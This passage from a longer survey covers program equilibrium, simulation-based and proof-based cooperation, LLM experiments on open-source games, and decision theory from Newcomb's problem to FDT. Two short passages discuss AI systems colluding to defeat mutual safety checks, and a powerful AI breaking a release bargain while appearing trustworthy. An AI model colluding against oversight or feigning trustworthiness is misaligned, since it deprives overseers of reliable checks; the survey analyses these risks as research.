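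### Programs that read each other

Without a court or a mediator, two agents might each promise, "I will cooperate if you will." These promises don't settle what the agents will do, because both are kept if both agents cooperate and also if both defect. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), made such promises precise by having each player submit a computer program that can read the other program's code before it outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

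One such program, which later writers named CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Neither player therefore gains by deviating from mutual cooperation, even though they play the game only once.

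The same idea works for other games and for more players. Every program contains the moves the players want to make and a punishment for each player. If one player's program differs from the rest, the others carry out that player's punishment. Tennenholtz used this to prove a folk theorem for games played once. Under the theorem, a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could produce by choosing their moves independently, including at random, as long as nobody gets less than the others could limit them to. As in repeated games, some of these payoffs are very unequal.

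However, CliqueBot is fragile. Two versions that differ by a single space will defect against each other, even though they otherwise behave identically. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that if AI systems manage two charitable funds, each may need code for its own fund's causes, so their programs cannot be identical. A player could add a list of acceptable programs, but someone would have to draw it up in advance. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a world of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

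### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, instead of comparing the two programs' texts. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

The outcome is much less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with this rule. One might expect the search for a proof to be circular, so that both programs eventually stop searching and defect.

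In fact they cooperate, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a proof system can establish that if a certain statement is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument for the two FairBots goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If there were a proof of this statement, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate. The statement would then be true.
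3. Step 2 follows from the code of the two programs, so the proof system can establish it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each finds the proof and cooperates.

The argument does not work for mutual defection because FairBot has no instruction to defect when it finds a proof of defection. It defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails. The two programs can also be written differently, even in different programming languages.

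A real program would have to stop searching for proofs eventually. The argument still holds if the programs check all proofs up to a large enough length, though Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are often very inefficient. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the theory for limited searches into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It also settles an open problem about what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect.

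FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. PrudentBot, by the same researchers, avoids this with a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. The researchers looked for a sense in which some program of this type might be the best possible, but ran into several obstacles.

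### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also find out what its opponent will do by running it. But if both programs do this, they simulate each other in an endless loop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would act against it and makes the same move.

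When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 1%, the chain averages 100 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the real game, where both players are certain to cooperate.

A player who always defects against this program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 available from cooperating if ε is below 1/2. The same condition applies in the standard game, where cooperating is better if p_C − p_D exceeds 1/2. Here the program always cooperates with a cooperator and cooperates with a defector with probability ε, so p_C − p_D is 1 − ε.

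Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat because it also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent, except that the earlier "rounds" are simulations. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), he proves that his program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other and that submitting them is an equilibrium, so players don't have to agree on a method in advance.

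The table shows what a player gets in the standard game by submitting each program, with ε at 1%:

| Program submitted | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against its own copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Oesterheld's program** | 2 | 0.99 | 2 | 2 |

These figures leave out computing costs. Suppose that each simulation a program runs slightly reduces its player's payoff. Against Oesterheld's program, a player could submit "always cooperate" and still get 2 without running any simulations, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are no longer in equilibrium. Once one player cooperates unconditionally, the other does best to defect. The reduction may be too small for anyone to bother avoiding, and raising ε makes it smaller. With ε at 40%, the average chain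 is only 2.5 runs long, but a defector gets 1.8, so a player loses less by defecting.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* why this approach does not work well with more than two players. With three, each program has two others to simulate, so the number of simulations can grow at every step. Unless ε is at least 1/2, there is some chance that the simulations never stop.

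### When agents watch a simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two agents who watch the same simulation of their game before they choose. If there is only one simulation, the agents defect, because after watching it they know that they are in the real game and that nobody will respond to what they do now.

The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation before they choose, the agents in that simulation do the same, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, the device has a fixed chance at each level, say 1%, of not running another simulation. An agent about to choose has seen every simulation below its own level, but it cannot tell whether it is in the real game or in a simulation that other agents are watching.

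Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and let p be the chance that the device runs a simulation when asked. An agent that has seen only cooperation should give probability 1 − p to being in the real game. If it is in the real game, defecting gains it 1. If it is in a simulation, the agents above will see the defection and defect as well, and the real game will end with 1 each instead of 2. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when p ≥ 1/2. If the device has a 1% chance of refusing, defecting gives the agent a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of gaining 1.

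The same condition applied to δ, the chance of another round, in the repeated game. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two settings are strategically equivalent, meaning that any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. Only payoffs from the real game count, but it comes after exactly k simulations with probability pᵏ(1 − p), and round k + 1 of the repeated game has the same relative weight when δ = p.

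So the folk theorem applies here too, including its unfair equilibria. For example, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. The researchers expect that agents would have to agree to use the device, and would agree only if they all expected to be better off.

The agents must care only about the real game, even when they are in a simulation, and they must be unable to tell the two apart. An agent that could tell would defect in the real game. The researchers consider the objection that a capable agent might always find some experiment that exposes a simulation. If agents can't tell, though, their reason to cooperate doesn't depend on a disputed decision theory. An agent may be in a simulation that its partner is watching, so its move may cause the partner's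 response.

### Partial and false disclosure

Readable code is useful only if the program shown is the one that will run. Suppose the agent sees a program that will cooperate if and only if the agent's own program does, but thinks the probability that it is genuine is h. If it is fake, the real program always defects. The threshold is the same as for a partner who might copy the agent's move in the sequential game, so the agent should cooperate if h is above 1/2.

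Agents may also see only part of each other's code. An agent might be able to query another model without seeing its weights, or know only that the same company made them both. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. The model reduces to an ordinary program game with full information and to the original prisoner's dilemma with none. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could be sustained in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

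They see this as a concern because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check or argue against one another, and those checks fail if the systems cooperate instead. A designer who wants to prevent this might limit what the systems can learn about each other.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

Formal proofs about large programs are hard to find, and simulating such programs can take a lot of computation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that read another agent's code and respond to it. This approach lacks the guarantees of a proof, so it depends heavily on the models' accuracy.

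Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well twelve language models could predict a program's behavior from its code. They used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was not relying much on names such as "tit-for-tat". Step-by-step reasoning helped weaker models a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%.

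This is encouraging, but the test doesn't show how a program would respond to defection, which an agent also needs to know when deciding whether to cooperate. A program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with cooperators both count as cooperative.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program that could read its opponent's code and play ten rounds. Before writing the next one, it saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, told others to do so without deception or exploitation, and allowed a third group to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

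The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler over time, and the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The models kept reacting to each other's programs. A language model acting as judge found no link to the opponent's previous program in only 9.9% of cases after the first stage. Because there were ten stages of ten rounds each, ordinary reciprocity could explain much of the cooperation, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether readable code would be enough for cooperation in a game played once.

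Cooperation also did not always prevail when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins. Each player had a colour and lost 2 points whenever the other player took a coin of that colour. In this game, the pure payoff maximisers displaced both other types.

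## The dispute over treating your own choice as evidence

Contracts, mediators and readable code all let an agent affect what its partner does. Suppose instead that two agents reason in much the same way but choose only once, at the same time, with no contract and no view of each other's code. Each agent's choice is then evidence about the other's but has no influence on it. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether such evidence is a reason to cooperate, and much of the argument concerns a puzzle about two boxes.

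### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous in a 1969 essay. A being that is extremely good at predicting people's choices sets out two boxes, and an agent may take both or only the second. The first box contains $1,000. If the being predicted that the agent would take only the second box, it has already put $1 million there. Otherwise it has left that box empty.

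| | Million in the second box | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only the second box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Gardner's 1974 magazine column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* includes Nozick's restatement of the two opposing arguments. The first favors taking only the second box, because an agent who does so will almost certainly find the million in it, while an agent who takes both boxes will almost certainly find it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. The second argument favors taking both boxes, because the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way an agent who takes both gets $1,000 more.

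EDT supports the first argument and CDT supports the second. The predictor doesn't have to be very good for the two theories to disagree. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount, EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Many of Gardner's readers thought that people who take both boxes are trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that these people expect to end up with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both. In the first 148 letters, 89 readers favoured one box and 37 favoured both, while the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the conditions of the puzzle. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

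### The prisoner's dilemma as two Newcomb problems

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that although nobody is likely to meet Newcomb's predictor, people face the same problem whenever they play a prisoner's dilemma against someone who thinks as they do. In his version of the dilemma, each player can take $1,000 or decline it. If a player declines, the other player receives $1 million. Nothing a player does affects whether they receive the million themselves. The only difference from Newcomb's problem is that the million depends on the other player's choice instead of a prediction.

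Lewis thought this difference was superficial. The prediction does not have to come before the choice, as long as the agent cannot influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction. The million only has to depend on some process whose result could support one. A good process would be to put a replica of the agent in the same predicament and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other player.

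EDT can recommend declining the thousand even when the other player is a rather poor replica of the agent. Lewis measures a replica's reliability by averaging the agent's probability that the replica will match if the agent takes the thousand and the probability that it will match if the agent declines. EDT recommends declining when this average is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. For sums of money, r is 0.001, so the threshold is 50.05%, the same as in Newcomb's problem.

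If the thousand is worth 1 unit of utility and the million is worth 2, the payoffs in Lewis's game are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Then r is 1/2, so the average reliability must exceed 3/4. Since the average reliability is (1 + p_C − p_D)/2, this is the same as the familiar condition that p_C − p_D must exceed 1/2.

The philosopher J. Howard Sobel objected that two players can expect to choose alike without being in a Newcomb problem. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it will cooperate and has separate grounds for being 99% sure that its partner will. It is then about 98% sure that they will choose alike. But it would expect its partner to cooperate even if it defected, so p_C and p_D are both 0.99, and EDT recommends defection. Lewis's measure gives the right answer in this case, since the average reliability is only 1/2. EDT's recommendation depends on how much the agent's expectation about its partner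 would change with its own choice, which can't be determined from a high chance of agreement alone.

Another philosopher, Bermúdez, raised the opposite worry. If the players are nearly certain to choose alike, two of the four outcomes are practically impossible, and he doubts that such players are still in a prisoner's dilemma. One reply is that Lewis's argument never needed near-certainty. Causal decision theorists would also reply, as Bonanno describes, that an outcome can be causally possible even if an agent is sure it won't happen, and that a rational agent has to consider what it could bring about.

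### The arguments about a twin

Applied to the twin prisoner's dilemma, the case for cooperating on EDT is:

1. An agent should choose the option with the best expected outcome, given that it chooses that option.
2. The twin decides in the same way, so it will very probably cooperate if the agent cooperates and defect if the agent defects.
3. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to the agent, and mutual defection is worth 1.
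4. So if the twin is similar enough, the agent should cooperate.

The case for defecting on CDT is:

1. An agent should choose the option that would bring about the best outcome.
2. The agent's choice has no effect on the twin's.
3. Whatever the twin does, defecting gets the agent 1 more.
4. So the agent should defect, however similar the twin is.

The two sides can agree on the facts. Lewis would defect, but he agreed that people who cooperate with like-minded partners will probably find that their partners cooperate too. The two sides disagree about the first premise. This matters most when the other player is an exact copy of you, where EDT values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, while a causal decision theorist defects and expects to get 1.

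Leslie (1991) thinks the case of an exact copy should persuade anyone. He imagines a universe in two halves, with a double in the other half who does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone the right way here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and says it is just as good as causation for getting things done, though it isn't causation. He thinks Lewis's own points lead to this view. A causal decision theorist can reply that the distant bird's fate never depended on his throw, however well the throw predicts it.

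Hofstadter used symmetry to argue for cooperation. He called players "superrational" if they recognise that others who think as they do will reach the same answer. Such a player can ignore the outcomes in which the two players choose differently, and mutual cooperation is the better of the two that remain. In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983), he deplored the failure to recognise this symmetry in conflicts from small ones to the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. But he worked mainly from examples and never published a full theory.

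Even in a symmetric game, always cooperating may not be the best shared policy. Suppose the reward for defecting on a cooperator were 5 instead of 3, and each player could randomise independently. If both cooperated with probability 3/4, they would average 2.125 each, slightly more than the 2 from always cooperating.

In other games it isn't clear what "the same choice" means. Daley and Sadowski (2014), in *A Strategic Model of Magical Thinking*, give the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers the ballet and the other a boxing match. Making the same choice could mean that both go to the ballet or that each goes to their own favourite. A player who expects a like-minded partner to make the same choice has to know which meaning applies.

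Sympathy may also influence people's intuitions about twins, since few people want to betray someone just like themselves. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* removes the sympathy by pitting humanity against a machine that cares only about making paperclips. Each has one chance to seize some of a substance that can cure a deadly disease or be turned into paperclips. Each side's possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, counted in billions of lives for humanity and in single paperclips for the machine. Most people would rather save 3 billion lives and let the machine have nothing than save 2 billion and let it have two paperclips. Yet both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If humanity has a reason to cooperate here, it must come from a link between the two choices.

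### How similar is similar enough?

An agent might think that its partner is "80% similar" to itself, but this can mean two different things.

The number s may be the probability that the partner matches the agent's move rather than doing the opposite. Cooperation is then better when s is above the familiar threshold of 3/4.

Or it may mean that the partner copies the agent's move with probability b and otherwise makes a fixed move. As with a partner who moves second, the fixed move affects p_C and p_D equally. The difference between them is b, so cooperation is better when b is above 1/2.

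Here "copies" describes only the correlation between the two choices. The partner doesn't see the agent's move, so a causal decision theorist would defect on either reading, however high the number is.

The table shows how much more an EDT agent expects from cooperating than from defecting, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| Stated similarity | As a chance of matching (s) | As a chance of copying (b) |
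|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| 60% | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 70% | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 80% | +0.2 | +0.6 |

The two readings give opposite advice between 50% and 75%, but their thresholds describe the same partner. A partner who copies the agent half the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin will match the agent three quarters of the time.

The psychologist Ilan Fischer built a theory on the chance of matching, called subjective expected relative similarity. It says that a player should cooperate when its estimate of this chance exceeds

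(T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. The standard payoffs give 3/4, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give 5/7, or about 0.71. Each player makes their own estimate of how similar they are, so two players can disagree. Fischer also meant the theory to describe what people do, and in his experiments students cooperated more when he led them to see their opponent as similar.

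In Daley and Sadowski's model, a player believes its opponent will match its choice with some probability and otherwise choose independently. With the standard payoffs, the threshold for that probability is again 1/2. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the threshold depends on what the player expects an independent opponent to do. It is 1/2 if the player expects cooperation and 1/3 if it expects defection.

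Daley and Sadowski call this way of thinking "magical" and treat it as a mistake, but they note that it leads to the same behaviour as evidential reasoning. So a player's cooperation can't show whether the player believes it influences its opponent or merely takes its own choice as evidence.

### What functional decision theory adds

Functional decision theory (FDT), developed by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers a third account of what an agent is choosing. Two calculators running the same program show the same answer because they carry out the same calculation, even though neither affects the other. Likewise, under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run. The Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's Problem* applies this idea to the two boxes, arguing that the output of the agent's procedure affects both what the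 agent takes and what an accurate predictor foresees, so the agent should want that output to be "one box".

FDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy because the same output decides both moves. EDT also recommends cooperating, but its reason is that the agent's choice is evidence about the copy's move, which FDT doesn't treat as a separate event.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the difference precise with diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. One point in the diagram stands for the agent's decision, D, and another for the rule that produces it, written D̃. If the agent has observed nothing relevant, the three theories calculate the expected utility of an option as follows:

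- EDT: E[U | D = d]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d)]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

EDT conditions on the decision, as an observer who learned of it would. The decision is evidence about the rule, which is evidence about the twin. The "do" in the other formulas means setting something from outside. CDT sets the decision and cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision no longer carries information about the twin. FDT sets the rule instead.

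Whether setting a rule changes the twin's move depends on what "setting" means. If it means altering the program on the agent's own machine, the twin's move stays the same. If it means supposing that the shared code gives a different result everywhere, the twin's move changes too. FDT needs this second, "logical" notion of causation to recommend cooperation.

FDT also differs from the standard forms of EDT and CDT in another way. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the thousand behind. An EDT agent who sees the million has nothing more to learn about it, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. An FDT agent ignores what it has seen when it evaluates a rule. It picks the rule that does best overall, which is to take only the second box. MacDermott and colleagues call such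 theories updateless, and they work out the verdicts of updateless versions of EDT and CDT as well:

| | Newcomb's problem | With transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| **CDT** | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| **Updateless EDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | one box | one box | defect |
| **FDT** | one box | one box | cooperate |

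The agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma observe nothing before they choose, so ignoring observations makes no difference. FDT recommends cooperation only because it takes into account the logical link between the twins' choices.

FDT's weak point is that nobody has a formal theory of such links. A researcher could estimate what EDT needs by watching many pairs of similar agents choose. For CDT, the researcher could randomly assign one agent's move in each pair, and would find that the other agent's move didn't change. FDT requires knowing what the other agent would have done if the decision procedure had given a different output. MacDermott and colleagues say we can't yet explain how an FDT agent could find this out, even in principle.

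The answer seems obvious for exact copies, but much less so for agents that are only partly alike, such as two AI systems with different code but much the same training data. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner is an exact copy. Otherwise the partner is a different system whose choices are loosely correlated with the agent's, with a gap of 1/3 between p_C and p_D. The overall gap is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.6, so EDT recommends cooperation. If only exact copies count under FDT, the gap is 0.4 and the agent should defect. If some of the looser resemblance also counts, the agent may have to cooperate, but FDT as it stands has no rule for how much of it to count.

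MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only ordinary probabilities, and it seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

### Common causes

The main objection to evidential reasoning is that it seems to give absurd advice when a choice and an outcome share a cause. In Nozick's example in Gardner's column, a man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also tends to make people scholarly. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but he chooses baseball because choosing academia would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice cannot change who his father was.

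Philosophers often use a similar case, the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. A person who enjoys smoking would gain nothing by giving it up. Causal decision theorists make the same argument about the twin prisoner's dilemma. They say that the twins' shared make-up causes both moves, and that an agent that cooperates in order to have a cooperative twin is like the man who plays baseball in order to have a healthy father.

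Nozick thought that taking both boxes was the right choice, but he warned against settling a hard case merely by finding a similar case that is easy. Anyone who argues this way must also explain why the hard case seems harder, and that explanation must not be a reason to decide the hard case differently.

According to the tickle defence of EDT, the theory doesn't give the absurd advice. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by making them want to. A person who notices this desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. Nozick saw a similar difficulty in his own example. The man's preference for the academic life should be as strong a sign of the gene as his choosing it, so playing baseball against that preference would hardly reassure him.

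### What the agent already knows about itself

This defence may prove too much, since it can also remove the reason to cooperate with a twin. Suppose two players come from the same family. With equal probability, either both are of a trusting type that cooperates 90% of the time, or both are of a wary type that cooperates 10% of the time. An agent that doesn't know its type learns a lot from its own choice:

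- p_C = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- p_D = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The difference is 0.64, so EDT recommends cooperation. Suppose the agent notices while deliberating that it is the trusting type. It then expects its partner to cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever it chooses, so p_C and p_D are equal and EDT recommends defection. The agent's knowledge of its type has screened off the evidence its choice would have given.

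Whether self-knowledge screens off the evidence from an agent's choice depends on what the two agents share. If they share only an inclination, an agent that knows its own inclination may learn little more from its choice. If they share the whole decision procedure, knowing the inclination isn't enough. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent knows that its twin has identical code but can find out what the code does only by deciding. It therefore has nothing that could screen off the evidence until it has decided, and by then it no longer needs the evidence.

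A related question is whether agents can predict their own choices at all. Bonanno lists several authors who think that an agent cannot deliberate about an option while assigning a probability to choosing it. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this was "deliberation crowds out prediction". One objection is that most people are quite sure they won't jump out of a window tomorrow. The economist Itzhak Gilboa answers that a person can predict a later choice, much as she would predict someone else's, but not the one she is making now. If Gilboa is right, p_C and p_D must be beliefs that the agent holds while both options are still open. The two could then differ, but this doesn't show that they should.

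Bonanno also notes that game theorists readily accept this kind of correlation between other people's choices. If two players went to the same business school, a third may reasonably expect them to act alike, without knowing what they learned there or supposing that either influences the other. He concludes that a player's belief in the same correlation between herself and her opponent might be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational. A causal decision theorist could accept this and still defect, because the third player is only predicting the other two, and her own choice is not one of the correlated ones.

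### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn worked this kind of correlation into game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player treats the others' moves as causally and probabilistically independent of its own. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, keeps the causal independence but drops the probabilistic independence. Each player judges an option by what the others would probably do given that the player chose it. A dependency equilibrium is, roughly, a probability distribution over the players' joint moves in which no player has a better option by that standard.

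Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. Both players cooperate, and each believes that if it defected, the other would turn out to have defected too, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. According to *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003), this is the game's best dependency equilibrium for the players. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium if each player expects the other to defect no matter what it does itself.

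There are also equilibria in between. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and each of the two mismatches has probability 1/8. Then p_C is 3/4 and p_D is 1/4, and both moves are worth 1.5, so neither player has a reason to prefer one.

Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) aims to make cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma rational. The obvious objection is that the players must believe in some mysterious influence on each other. Spohn replies that they need only believe their decisions have a common cause. This makes their beliefs coherent, but it doesn't establish whether a player's actual partner is linked to it in this way. As with the folk theorem, several outcomes are possible, and the players need some other reason to expect one of them. A causal decision theorist will also reject the definition of a dependency equilibrium, because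 it assumes that players should judge their moves by the evidence those moves provide.

### Who ends up richer

People who take one box ask those who take both, "If you're so rational, why ain'cha rich?" With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Among exact twins, those who cooperate get 2 each and those who defect get 1 each.

Causal decision theorists accept these figures but deny that they measure rationality. On their view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them a full box, and each could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A two-boxer who finds the second box empty still got all the money available. One economist who wrote to Gardner complained that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people, when they should compare what a single person would get from each choice. Nozick thought this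 left the problem unsolved, since the two sides disagree about which probabilities a single person should use.

The argument also counts against EDT. When the boxes are transparent, EDT agents take both and do as badly as CDT agents. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent committed to leaving the thousand whenever it sees the million would average $990,010. So anyone who thinks richer agents must be more rational has a reason to prefer an updateless theory to EDT.

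CDT can recommend such commitments too, provided the agent makes them early enough. Some of Gardner's correspondents said they would try to settle on one box if the being made its prediction after they had begun to think about the problem, but would take both if the prediction came earlier. Similarly, if an agent about to be copied can bind itself to cooperate with its copies, and the copies will inherit that commitment, CDT favours doing so because it causes them all to cooperate. After the copying, each uncommitted copy has a causal reason to defect.

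Repetition may explain some of the appeal of taking one box. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, uses Lewis's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma to argue that an agent should take one box if it faces the problem indefinitely often and both boxes if it faces it once. People used to dealing with the same partners again may bring the habits of the repeated game to the single one, which could explain why cooperating feels right. This doesn't answer someone who has set repetition aside and still thinks the twin's choice is a reason to cooperate.

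### When the partner's choice doesn't depend on the agent's

An agent that follows FDT cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants, which requires its partner's cooperation to depend on its own. Soares has argued at length that such an agent does not always cooperate, even with other agents that follow FDT. Against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, p_C and p_D are both 1, so the agent defects and gets 3.

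Soares allows for an exception. Suppose 10% of an agent's partners are such rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with them and with rocks. With the standard payoffs, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 2. One that exploits the rocks gets 3 from them but only 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.2. Exploiting the rocks gives a higher average only if they make up more than half of the partners. So what an agent does with one partner can depend on which other partners it expects to meet and what they can tell about it.

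He mainly criticizes the hope that a powerful AI with alien goals would share resources with humanity as part of a bargain. People might agree to release such a system if it will later give them half of what it gains. But the system benefits from sharing only if their decision to release it depends on whether it will share. If they cannot tell what it will do, and release it because a 50% chance of a good outcome seems acceptable, they would release a system that breaks its promise just as readily as one that shares. Then p_C and p_D are equal, and the system does better by keeping everything.

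The dependence could in principle be partial. If people released 90% of the systems that would keep their promise and 30% of those that wouldn't, the gap would be 0.6, which is enough with the standard payoffs. Soares thinks humans are unlikely to achieve anything like this. A system that means to keep its promise has a reason to make its workings easy to read, but one that means to break it has a reason to look just as trustworthy. People would have to understand a system's mind in depth to tell the difference.

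## How agents come to hold beliefs about each other

Every condition for cooperation so far has started from probabilities that the agent already holds, such as p_C and p_D. Expected utility theory covers how to choose given these probabilities, but not how to form them. The agent might form them by assuming that its partner is rational and working out what it would do, or by observing the partner's behavior. If the two are alike, the agent might also examine itself to predict what its partner will do.

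### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, treated a player's beliefs about an opponent much like her beliefs about anything else. She forms them from whatever evidence she has, then picks the option with the highest expected utility. The philosopher Isaac Levi explains in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* that this means no rule of Bayesian rationality determines what probability she should give to another player's move. The other players' goals, whether they are rational, and whether they think she is rational are all empirical questions. So rational players can finish a game without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

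On this view, the number of players in a game matters little, and so does whether one player's gain is the other's loss. Whether the game is repeated matters more, presumably because earlier rounds provide evidence.

The game theorist John Harsanyi answered in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this throws away information. If players are rational and expect each other to be, each can use that fact to work out what the others will do. He thought game theory could also give a rough guide to what imperfectly rational players will do.

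On Kadane and Larkey's view, Ann can be 40% confident that Bob will continue in the centipede game if that is what her evidence suggests. Under Aumann's assumption of common knowledge of rationality, that probability would be zero. Nau (2011) describes the general conflict in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*: subjective probability theory allows any internally consistent beliefs, while game theorists expect equilibrium conditions to determine them, often uniquely.

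Harsanyi's own theory also requires players' beliefs about each other's characteristics to come from a common prior, as *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* explains. Their beliefs must fit together as though each player had been drawn at random from a population with known proportions of each type. Two players can then disagree about how likely a partner is to reciprocate, but only if they have seen different things.

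### What rationality rules out

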